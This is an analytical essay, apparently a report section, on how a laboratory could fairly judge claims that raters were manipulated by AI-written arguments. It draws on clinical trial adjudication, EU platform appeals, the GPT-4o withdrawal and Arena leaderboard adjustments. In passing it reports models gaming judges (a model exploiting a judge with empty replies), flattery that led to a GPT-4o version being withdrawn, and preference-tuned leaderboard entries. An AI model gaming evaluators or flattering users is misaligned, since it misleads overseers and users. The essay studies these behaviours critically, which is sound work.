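Heart failure trials show that a committee can overrule many of local investigators' judgments without improving the result. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, pooled seven double-blind trials with 46,691 patients. Depending on the trial, committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the heart failure hospitalisations that investigators had reported. Patients generally had a similar risk of death whether the committee had confirmed or rejected their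 hospitalisations. In one trial, 36.4% of patients with rejected hospitalisations later died, compared with 36.7% of those with confirmed ones. Estimated treatment effects changed little between investigator-reported and committee-confirmed outcomes.

Committees sometimes reject an event because the paperwork is incomplete, not because they think the local doctor was wrong. Many of the rejected hospitalisations may therefore have been false dismissals. A committee on exploited judgments could make the same mistake if it discounted raters who kept no notes on why an argument convinced them.

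Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, and sponsors save money by doing without committees. Still, the result fits the cancer evidence, and the review *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* says that central adjudication is also common in stroke trials despite lacking a strong evidence base.

The analogy has an important limit. Local investigators accuse no one and judge scans and symptoms against detailed medical definitions, whereas a laboratory's staff may be deciding whether to throw out a result they dislike, under a much vaguer definition. The trials give no reason to expect such staff to come within 5% of an outsider's verdict. They do suggest an outside committee adds most when the insiders know which side a verdict will help. A laboratory may therefore gain less from hiring new fact-checkers if it can hide the conclusion from its own.

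### AI judges

A laboratory could give the decision to an AI system to avoid all these human loyalties, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI systems are unreliable in close cases. Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues, for example, was accurate on clear passages but unreliable on difficult ones.

Even a low rate of alarms can add up over a conversation. If a judge flags 1.9% of replies from a model with no side to argue, as that one did, and the flags are independent, a rule that fails any conversation with a flagged reply will fail about 17% of ten-reply conversations.

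Accuracy figures also don't show whether a judge's mistakes favour one side. Two judges could each be wrong about 40 of 100 difficult passages, but one might spread its errors evenly between the sides while the other mostly made the error of condemning arguments against eating meat. A laboratory needs the side-swap test to tell them apart.

AI judges suit that test better than human judges do. A person who has read one version of an argument will recognise the other, but a model can assess each in a separate session with no memory of the other. The laboratory can therefore compare the same judge's verdicts on both versions hundreds of times, and outsiders with access to the same model and instructions can repeat the comparison.

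But the model's verdict depends on who chose the model and wrote its instructions. A developer could try five models with ten sets of instructions and keep the combination that produces a verdict against the unwelcome argument, so it should commit to both before the panel meets. Related models, such as Claude and the Claude model that rated its conversations for Anthropic, may also share blind spots, and a judge trained on human ratings may have learned the raters' weaknesses. An AI system trained against a particular judge can also learn what that judge misses, as the model in Zhao's experiment did with its empty replies.

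Staff also cannot rely on their own impression that an AI judge is fair, since people tend to see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased. An AI judge is therefore better suited to picking out passages for people to examine, and to testing those people for consistency, than to giving the final verdict.

### Comparing the options

The table sets the main candidates against the four sources of dependence.

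| Adjudicator | Who appoints and pays | Who supplies the evidence | Shares the accuser's view? | Open to the same influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The accuser | The accuser | Often | Yes, and to colleagues' opinions |
| Outside body | Often the accuser, by contract | Mostly the accuser, unless the body can demand files | Depends on who picks its members | Yes |
| Panel with opposing views | Whoever convenes it | Both sides, if each can submit material | Some members do and others do not | Yes, but members may resist different parts of it |
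| Court | The state | The parties and their experts | A danger mainly when the state is the accuser | Yes, though also exposed to each side's criticism |
| AI judge | Whoever selects the model | Whoever writes the prompt | It may, through training or instructions | Yes, especially if a related model wrote the argument |

A developer can reduce its financial control over an outside body by paying it through a trust, as Meta does for the board that hears appeals about its platforms. The developer would still control the evidence, so the body should be able to demand any file that the developer's staff have seen.

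Courts offer the strongest guarantees where judges are independent, but they are slow and expensive, and few disputes over a rating panel would reach one. They offer little protection where the state controls them, as the Soviet trials showed.

For most laboratories, the best arrangement is probably a panel with opposing views, appointed by an outside body for a fixed fee. For a question about meat, the panel might include vegetarians and livestock farmers, and each side could add to the evidence. A verdict of exploitation should need support from members on both sides. Otherwise, a side with one more seat could dismiss the other's judgments. This rule gives each side a veto, so it will let through some exploited judgments that a simple majority would have caught.

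### If the adjudicators can be exploited too

Every adjudicator in the table can be misled, and so can anyone the laboratory appoints to check them, however many levels of review it adds. If the possibility of exploitation were enough to disqualify a judgment, it would also disqualify every verdict on whether a judgment was exploited.

Diversity helps when adjudicators make different mistakes. Suppose five adjudicators are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 6%. But if all five are wrong in the same 10% of cases, and their errors in the remaining cases are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 11%, even though each adjudicator is still wrong in 20% overall. Adding more adjudicators with the same weakness cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10%.

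People who disagree about meat may still share such a weakness. Vegetarians and farmers might all trust confident prose or believe the same false statistic. A laboratory should therefore also vary what the adjudicators see. Some might check isolated claims without reading the essay, while others read the essay without the accuser's memo. If only those who read the memo find exploitation, the memo may have led them to that conclusion.

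Repeating a review does little if the same institution conducts it each time. Soviet law required a commission to reconsider each patient's confinement twice a year. The American delegation's report, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, found that these reviews usually took less than ten minutes and involved no independent decision. A patient could have many reviews without anyone reexamining the diagnosis.

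New reviewers can change the result, as they did when the psychologists' board turned against a report that most of its members had liked. The change brought out specific objections that Singer's supporters could examine and answer, but it doesn't prove that the later verdict was right.

Research on repeated assessment in medicine depends on a similar condition. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) used simulations to study questions such as how many assessors a trial needs. The simulations assumed that errors were equally common in both treatment groups, as one would typically expect when assessors do not know who received which treatment. If adjudicators can see an essay's conclusion and most of them dislike it, further reviews will make a biased verdict look more certain.

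An accuser who loses can always claim that the argument also exploited the adjudicators. To keep the accusation from becoming impossible to refute, the laboratory should judge this new claim by the same criteria it applied to the claim about the panel. The accuser would have to identify, for example, a false statement on which the adjudicators relied. Objections to an adjudicator's job, funding or known opinions should come before the verdict, unless the facts emerge only later. Otherwise, the accuser would have no reason to raise them unless the verdict was unfavourable.

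The laboratory also needs a rule for cases that the adjudicators cannot settle. In Fishman's case, the burden of proof let the judge rule on the testimony without deciding whether anyone can lose their free will to a religious group. A laboratory can put the burden on the accuser, so that a rater's judgment counts unless adjudicators from both sides find that it was exploited. Under this rule, an argument that misleads every adjudicator on one side will go unpunished, even if those on the other side see exactly what is wrong with it.

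## Giving the people judged a way to contest the verdict

Adjudicators from both sides of a question can still reach a wrong verdict because they don't know what the raters know. One rater may have changed her mind before she reached the false statement in an argument. Another may have worked on a pig farm and known at once that it was false. The adjudicators will learn this only if the laboratory tells the raters about the charge that their judgment was exploited and lets them answer it.

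### What a real challenge needs

A rater needs notice of the verdict, the specific reason for it, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, a deadline and a remedy. If any of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, a rater who isn't told the reason can only say that she disagrees, and a successful challenge doesn't help her if there is no remedy.

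In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes similar requirements for challenges to decisions by AI systems. He adds that silence from the institution should not count as a refusal, that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that a public register should list appeals and their outcomes. He warns that if appeals never change anything, people will learn that the process is a performance. He mainly argues that people accept authority more readily when they can question it, which is different from arguing that appeals make decisions more accurate.

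For the panel that read an argument against eating meat, a notice might say:

> On 3 March, the adjudicators found that your panel's result should not count. They applied criterion 1 (false statements) to paragraph 14 of the argument, which says that no pig farm in this country gives its animals straw. We have attached the full argument, both fact-checkers' reports, the comparison between groups, and our record of what you read and when you answered. You can reply by 31 March, and an adviser who does not work for us can help you. Reviewers who took no part in the first decision will respond to your points by 30 April. If they miss that date or reject the verdict, the result will count again, and we will correct any publication that left it out.

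Small obstacles can keep people from using a right to contest a verdict. Until recently, people in the EU who wanted to report illegal content on Facebook or Instagram had to click between 11 and 20 times to reach the right form, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of Meta's commitments binding. Meta now has four months to cut this to two clicks and make its moderation decisions easier to challenge.

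Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, as the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes. A laboratory that used an AI judge for its first verdict should follow the same rule, because a second run of the same judge would probably repeat its mistakes.

### Contesting a verdict and adapting to it

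An explanation can be true and easy to understand without helping anyone show that a decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two purposes an explanation can serve: recourse, which helps a person get a better decision in future, and contestation, which gives them grounds to demand that a past decision be reviewed or revoked.

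They examine counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. This gives her a goal, but it assumes that the refusal was sound.

Suppose a laboratory tells a rater that it would have counted her judgment if her rating had moved 25 points instead of 60. She can adapt by hiding her next change of mind, so the laboratory will have taught her to give false answers. She still cannot tell whether the verdict against her was wrong.

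The philosophers Huang and Grote use invented cases to show how counterfactual explanations can fail to reveal errors. In one, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation that mentioned this ratio would reveal the mistake, but the bank might choose another of the many true explanations. The bank could more simply show Aisha her file and ask if it is correct. A laboratory can do the same with its record of which version of an argument each rater read.

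Being free to choose among true explanations also helps anyone with something to hide. An employer might have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and might also have hired him if he had been white. Only the second fact gives him grounds for complaint, and the employer would rather tell him the first. Checking every possibility takes a lot of work because features can matter in combination. With ten suspect features, there are 1,023 combinations to test (2¹⁰ − 1).

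A laboratory could tell raters that it rejected their result because the argument was too long, without mentioning that it had accepted the result of an equally long argument for the other side. Raters should therefore be able to ask their own questions, including how the laboratory treated similar arguments for the opposite conclusion.

In another case, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation helps him only because he understands the medicine. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They accept that this would cost money, and that unlimited questions could expose private data or let someone reconstruct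 the model.

The proposal is untested and concerns fully automated decisions. It may be easier to apply to a rating panel, because human adjudicators can answer questions about their reasons directly, though perhaps not always candidly.

Huang and Grote also distinguish between the evidence needed to start a review and the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A laboratory should require little evidence to start a review. A rater who identifies one specific error, such as the wrong version of the argument in her record, should get a review even if she cannot yet show that it affected the verdict.

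### The starting presumption

On Huang and Grote's account, the person who received the decision has to find the error. Requiring the accuser to prove exploitation lightens this burden by presuming that the judgment is sound.

England and Wales have a presumption of this kind in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers decisions about adults who may be unable to decide for themselves. A person is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise. Rebutting the presumption requires showing that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. This is a process criterion, since it concerns how someone decides.

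In 2015, the Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, considered the case of a woman who refused dialysis that would probably have saved her life. She valued youth and glamour and did not want to live without what she called her "sparkle". The hospital argued that she could not weigh the information properly. The judge ruled that the hospital had not proved this, although many people might find her decision unreasonable or even immoral.

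The Act has worked less well outside the courts. In 2014, a House of Lords committee found that care professionals widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity. Some used it as a reason not to intervene and left vulnerable adults at risk, sometimes apparently to avoid responsibility for them. The committee also found that institutions were often too cautious and paternalistic to let people make unwise decisions. It relied mainly on testimony, so it could not measure how common either failure was.

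A laboratory could ignore the presumption in the raters' favor whenever it dislikes their conclusion, and it could also use the presumption as an excuse not to investigate a credible report of deception. The presumption should determine who has to prove that the raters' judgment was exploited, without preventing anyone from investigating.

The analogy with mental capacity is also limited, because an adversarial input can mislead people who have no mental impairment. English courts treat pressure from others as a separate matter from capacity, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have capacity but cannot choose freely because of coercion or undue influence. A laboratory that suspects deception should similarly claim that the argument was deceptive, without questioning the raters' competence.

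Some accusers doubt people's competence because of the group they belong to. Internalised oppression occurs when members of a group absorb prejudices against it. In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward object to philosophers who infer from some members' internalised oppression that the whole group lacks autonomy or cannot understand its own situation. That inference would need evidence of how common internalised oppression is, and Dular and Ward say the arguments they criticise provide none.

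Behaviour that appears to confirm the worry often has another explanation. Dular and Ward give the example of a woman who leaves her job to raise children. She may do this because her husband earns more and the family loses less money if she is the one who stops working, rather than because she believes that women belong at home.

Most of Dular and Ward's paper concerns the harm the worry does, such as making people distrust their own judgment. That harm is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the worry is false in any given case. Dular and Ward accept that some people internalise oppression. They also assert that members of dominant groups are much more likely to believe oppressive norms, which is also a generalisation about groups that needs evidence.

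If a laboratory says that women on the panel accepted an argument because society has taught women to defer, it has not shown why any particular woman accepted it. Even a reliable figure for how often women defer would be weak evidence about her. To show that her judgment was exploited, the laboratory would still need to identify something in the argument or in her response to it.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

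The EU has tested a right to contest decisions on a very large scale. Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up a post they reported, and they can also take the dispute to an independent body. According to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), eleven such bodies now exist, and users pay nothing. The platform bears the cost whoever wins. It must engage with the body's decision in good faith but does not have to follow it.

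The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives figures for the platforms' own complaint systems and for early out-of-court cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, gives its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026) and in the announcement of its next report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

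| Reviewer | Period | Cases counted | Platform's decision reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | First two years of the Act | 165 million decisions that users appealed | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies | First half of 2025 | Closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| User Rights | 2025 | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions after a review of the content | 59% |
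| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | Decisions after a review of the content | About 75% |

People who appeal are not a random sample, so these figures do not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. If users appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, reviewers will receive 20 wrong decisions and 19 right ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 51% of these appeals, although the platform was wrong only 5% of the time.

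The mix of cases also affects the reversal rate. About half of the 2,907 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed in the year to March 2026 concerned posts reported as hate speech that the platform had left up. The centre reversed 70% of these. Without them, its overall rate would have been 48% instead of 59%. The centre attributes its busiest month partly to strong engagement from user groups, whose choice of cases could also shift the rate. The later rise to about 75% may therefore be weak evidence that platforms became less accurate.

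A laboratory will have the same problem if it counts only the verdicts that raters challenge. To estimate how many false dismissals it makes, it should also have reviewers re-examine a random sample of unchallenged verdicts.

The appeals show that reviewers did not uphold many decisions when they looked at them again. The platforms themselves reversed about 50 million of their own. But the out-of-court reviewers, at least at Appeals Centre Europe, mainly checked whether the platform had applied its own rules, so a user could not win there by showing that a rule was unfair. A laboratory should let raters object to a criterion itself as well as to how it was applied, although a successful objection would normally change the criterion only for later panels.

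Access to the evidence has been the weakest part of the system. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 decisions in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Users won 88% of the time if these defaults are counted as reversals, but that figure mostly reflects missing content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but had obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those decisions.

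A default rule is still useful. If a laboratory refuses to hand over the argument or the fact-checkers' reports, its verdict should lapse, since otherwise it could protect a weak case by withholding the file. But the rule works only if the laboratory must then restore the judgment. Eder and colleagues report that the final handling of content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe regularly hears from frustrated users, many of whom have won by default but still cannot get their accounts back.

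Reviewers can also have the wrong incentives. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee structure now rewards the number of cases rather than the quality of decisions, though they call for empirical research on the effect. A fixed fee, like the one for adjudicators, would avoid much of this problem.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, and the protests resumed.

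Many observers thought people protested because they were attached to the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that some people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology. He also admitted that suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake, because people depended on them for their work.

Users' attachment to a model can be treated as a reason to disregard what they want. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, users' preference for GPT-4o is a symptom of what is wrong with the model. This could be true of some users, especially since OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered people. But OpenAI had its own interests in retiring the model, and the explanation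 does not show that any particular complaint was mistaken.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours and classed 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressing attachment. Naito concluded that attachment makes it harder for companies and regulators to change a model, and recommended measuring it before that happens.

The coding rules probably raised these percentages. Each post could have only one category, and Naito put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone. One Japanese post coded as attachment says that the old model felt warmer but also asks for the right to choose it again, and the count leaves out that request. The second coder was a version of GPT-5, the model that the protesters were complaining about. It agreed well with Naito, but both applied the same rules, so their agreement does not remove a bias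 in those rules.

A person can be attached to a tool and still be right that it does the job better. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and found signs of attachment, such as grief for a lost friend, in about 27%, and signs of practical dependence, such as disrupted work, in about 13%. About 6% had both, so nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment.

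Lai then tested whether complaints about lost choice tended to accompany demands for rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of other posts (a ratio of 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68). Among 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Loss of choice had no clear link to the language of attachment.

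The link with rights is less surprising than it sounds, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to it. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so the confidence interval, which treats the posts as independent, is probably too narrow. People who post under a protest hashtag may also differ from other users. Still, the study identifies a complaint that users' attachment to the model doesn't answer, because someone who objects to losing a choice without warning has a point about procedure.

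Keeman and Keeman tested one of the users' claims, that the newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote ten user messages for each of 14 emotional conversations, such as one with a grieving person and one with a teenager who had self-harmed, and sent the same messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran each conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

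| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Not significant (p = 0.115) |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Significant (p = 0.001) |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

In the conversation with a 17-year-old who self-harmed, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. This difference is a serious argument for replacing GPT-4o that does not depend on any theory about its users.

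The evidence on empathy is weaker. No human rated the replies. The judge was a commercial product from a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet independently validated it against human experts. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room to detect a difference, and a non-significant result does not prove that they were equal. The study also used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and fixed messages rather than real ChatGPT conversations.

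Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the models' approach to safety for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and Keeman and Keeman attribute its lack of devoted fans to how few people used it for conversation. They did not ask any users what they had noticed. Their own results show that the models did behave differently, so users may have noticed a real change but mistakenly called it a loss of empathy.

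OpenAI could have given users a better way to make their case by letting them compare unlabelled replies from both models on their own tasks. If a writer preferred GPT-4o's drafts without knowing which model had produced them, loyalty to the name could not explain the preference. The test would not show whether the preference was sound, because people might choose flattering replies even without labels. To assess that, the company would need to check the preferred replies for false statements or unsafe advice and show users what it found.

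Abiri warns against treating resistance to AI systems as ignorance or irrationality, and would take it as a sign that people have not been given reasons or a way to object. That is a sensible first assumption, though some resistance does rest on a mistake. The #Keep4o protesters won a temporary reversal through public pressure. A user with the same complaint but no audience would have had no comparable way to get an answer.

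### When a manipulated person protests

A person's protest should not count as proof that they were manipulated, because that would make the charge impossible to refute. It should not overturn the verdict either, since a manipulated person may also protest sincerely. New evidence about the process can change the verdict.

Suppose the adjudicators' verdicts of exploitation are right 75% of the time. If exploited raters are as likely to protest as those who were honestly persuaded and wrongly dismissed, a protest leaves that figure at 75%. But suppose 40% of wrongly dismissed raters, and only 5% of exploited ones, could show from a dated record that they had changed their minds before reaching the false statement. When a rater shows this, the chance that the verdict against her is right falls to about 27%.

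A rater might also contest the verdict by showing that the disputed statement is true, that she read a different version of the argument, or that she had written about the hidden sponsor before the panel met. A reviewer can check any of these without deciding whether she is sincere or whether her view about meat is correct.

Evidence from one rater may not be enough when the verdict concerns a whole panel. If the laboratory found that a false statement raised agreement by 12 percentage points, one vet could show that they recognised it as false without disproving its effect on the others. The laboratory should invite all the raters to respond, and should consider their evidence together. But if even one rater shows that the statement was true, the charge fails for the whole panel.

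Few people keep records of how they changed their minds, so the laboratory can ask all raters, before anyone makes an accusation, to mark the point in the argument where their view shifted. Like the accuser's list of influences, these marks record an event rather than a feeling. A rater without such a record should not lose a challenge for that reason.

Whoever produced the argument may also try to exploit the right to reply, for instance by using an AI system to write thousands of challenges. Reviewers can limit this by considering each distinct reason once, however many people submit it. They should not reject a good reason just because a campaign group supplied it, since raters may need help finding the relevant evidence.

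A rater who was in fact exploited will sometimes win because the accuser named the wrong statement or kept poor records. The laboratory should be able to bring the charge again if it finds new evidence, but only once and under the same published criteria. Without that limit, it could repeat the accusation until the rater no longer had the time or patience to answer.

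## Disclosing who gains from the verdict

A rater can contest a verdict by showing what she read and when she changed her mind, but most people who hear about the verdict were not on the panel and can't do this. They need to know who gains if the rater's judgment no longer counts, and to see enough of the results to work out whether that interest affected the verdict.

### What to publish

For the panel that read an argument against eating meat, the laboratory could publish a statement like this with the verdict:

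> Our evaluation team proposed criterion 1, and we paid for the fact-checking. We sell a recipe assistant to two supermarket chains that would prefer fewer people to think eating meat is wrong, so we gain from this verdict. The verdict hurts an animal-welfare charity that had planned to cite the panel. Of the raters who read the original argument, 58% agreed with it, compared with 46% of those who read it without the false statement. Before the panel met, we recorded that we hoped for a figure below 50%. Since January, the adjudicators have upheld seven of nine charges against results we did not want, and one of five against results we wanted.

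The laboratory has to record the result it wants before the panel meets. Otherwise it could decide afterwards which results it had "wanted" and make its record look balanced. Its interests are not only financial, since a researcher may want to protect a published theory. Some people also gain from a verdict they never asked for, as the leading candidate's rivals did when Romania's court annulled the presidential election.

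The running count reveals a pattern that no single case could. If the verdicts were unrelated to the laboratory's wishes, eight successful charges out of 14 would fall at least this heavily on unwelcome results about 6% of the time. This gives critics good reason to read the seven decisions, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because the unwelcome results may have relied on more false statements.

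### What a motive can show

A verdict that benefits the adjudicator may still be right. Suppose half of the judgments under suspicion are exploited. A disinterested adjudicator condemns 80% of the exploited judgments and 10% of the sound ones, so about 89% of the condemned judgments are exploited. An adjudicator with something to gain condemns 90% of the exploited judgments and 40% of the sound ones, which lowers the figure to about 69%. Readers should trust the second adjudicator less, but they would usually be wrong to assume the opposite of the verdict.

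A direct check is more useful than either figure. Once anyone can confirm that some pig farms do provide straw, it hardly matters who pointed out the false statement or why. Having nothing to gain doesn't prove much either, since an accuser may still dislike the conclusion.

### How Arena adjusts votes for style

Arena, the company that runs the best-known public ranking of chatbots, has to decide how far to trust its voters. Visitors to its site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before it took its current name.

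The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The site chooses the strengths that best fit the votes.

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, therefore added a term to the formula:

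P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here z is the difference between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, and γ is the estimated effect of each difference on the votes. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token difference is about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020) but about 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). After rescaling, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the other features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer on the rescaled measure, it should win about 56% of the votes.

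The adjustment keeps every vote but changes what the votes count towards. The table shows its effect on six of the 20 models that LMSYS listed.

| Model | Developer | Rank from votes alone | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
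| Grok-2-mini | xAI | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | OpenAI | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th if one adjusts only for length and 8th if one adjusts only for formatting, so anyone who could choose the features after seeing the results could move it six places.

Readers can easily count which companies gained from the full list. Nine models rose, six fell and five kept their rank. Both of Anthropic's models and five of OpenAI's seven rose, while both of xAI's fell. These counts don't show that LMSYS favoured anyone, since xAI's models may have written longer answers.

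A better reason to scrutinize the post is that LMSYS was trying to explain a result that had surprised people, which is when an accuser is most likely to find a fault that seems to explain it. LMSYS opens the post by asking why GPT-4o-mini does so well and why Claude ranks so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". In its favour, LMSYS applied one formula to every model, estimated the coefficients from the votes instead of choosing them, and released its data and code.

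### Whether style is a distortion

LMSYS describes the adjusted score as closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", but admits that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. It also warns that length can correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more accurate, and the formula would attribute part of that advantage to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a similar French site, says the 2024 work could not settle whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

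The French study found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked to winning votes. Few people would object to controlling for bold text, but a varied vocabulary may be part of what makes an answer good. An analyst who kept adding controls for features that predict votes would eventually control for most of what voters like.

Tone raises the same difficulty. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time. But the post's example of a "very negative" answer tells a user that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. That answer is both blunt and correct, so a vote on it could be a reaction to either quality.

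Some corrections need much less defence. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in May 2026 that voters in one kind of session favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected for this. Voters would presumably accept that correction, because no one thinks an answer is better for being on the left. Many would not accept a correction that treated their preference for a clearly laid-out answer as a mistake.

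Randomised trials, which LMSYS said it hoped to run, could show how many more votes the same content gets when it has headings and lists, but whether those votes should count depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff may want readability to count, while a researcher studying factual accuracy may not. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit people's preferences.

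The style-adjusted score measures something different from the unadjusted score. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own ranking, says that a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes when the answers do not differ in style. Arena's site has shown the adjusted view by default since May 2025, but Arena has also published the history of its rankings for text, images, search and documents, both with and without the adjustment. A reader who thinks style is part of quality can therefore use the unadjusted version, an option that few accusers give the people who disagree with them.

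### Private tests and paying customers

Publishing both versions does not help if some results never appear in either. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the best score. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Choosing the highest of many scores favors models that got lucky. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average.

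LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not deny that developers test several versions. It said any developer could do so and that LMArena had published its rules in March 2024. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink as new votes came in. It also said a simulation showing gains of more than 100 points used an arbitrary amount of variation.

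An 11-point lead means winning only about 51.6% of votes, but on the unadjusted text ranking that Arena now publishes, 11 points separate sixth place from thirteenth. LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect, and Singh and colleagues are right that it could affect a close ranking.

Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper puts the share of data at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights published. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

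Both sides had something to gain. Most of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they say they began the study after noticing that the site seldom showed voters one of their models. They disclosed this, and it is a good reason to check their work, but it does not affect the count of Meta's private models. LMArena was defending its own product when it replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had done no private testing before it submitted models for the study, so the figure is little evidence of how Cohere normally behaved.

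The critics also asked whether private testing rewards models that please voters without being better. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog).

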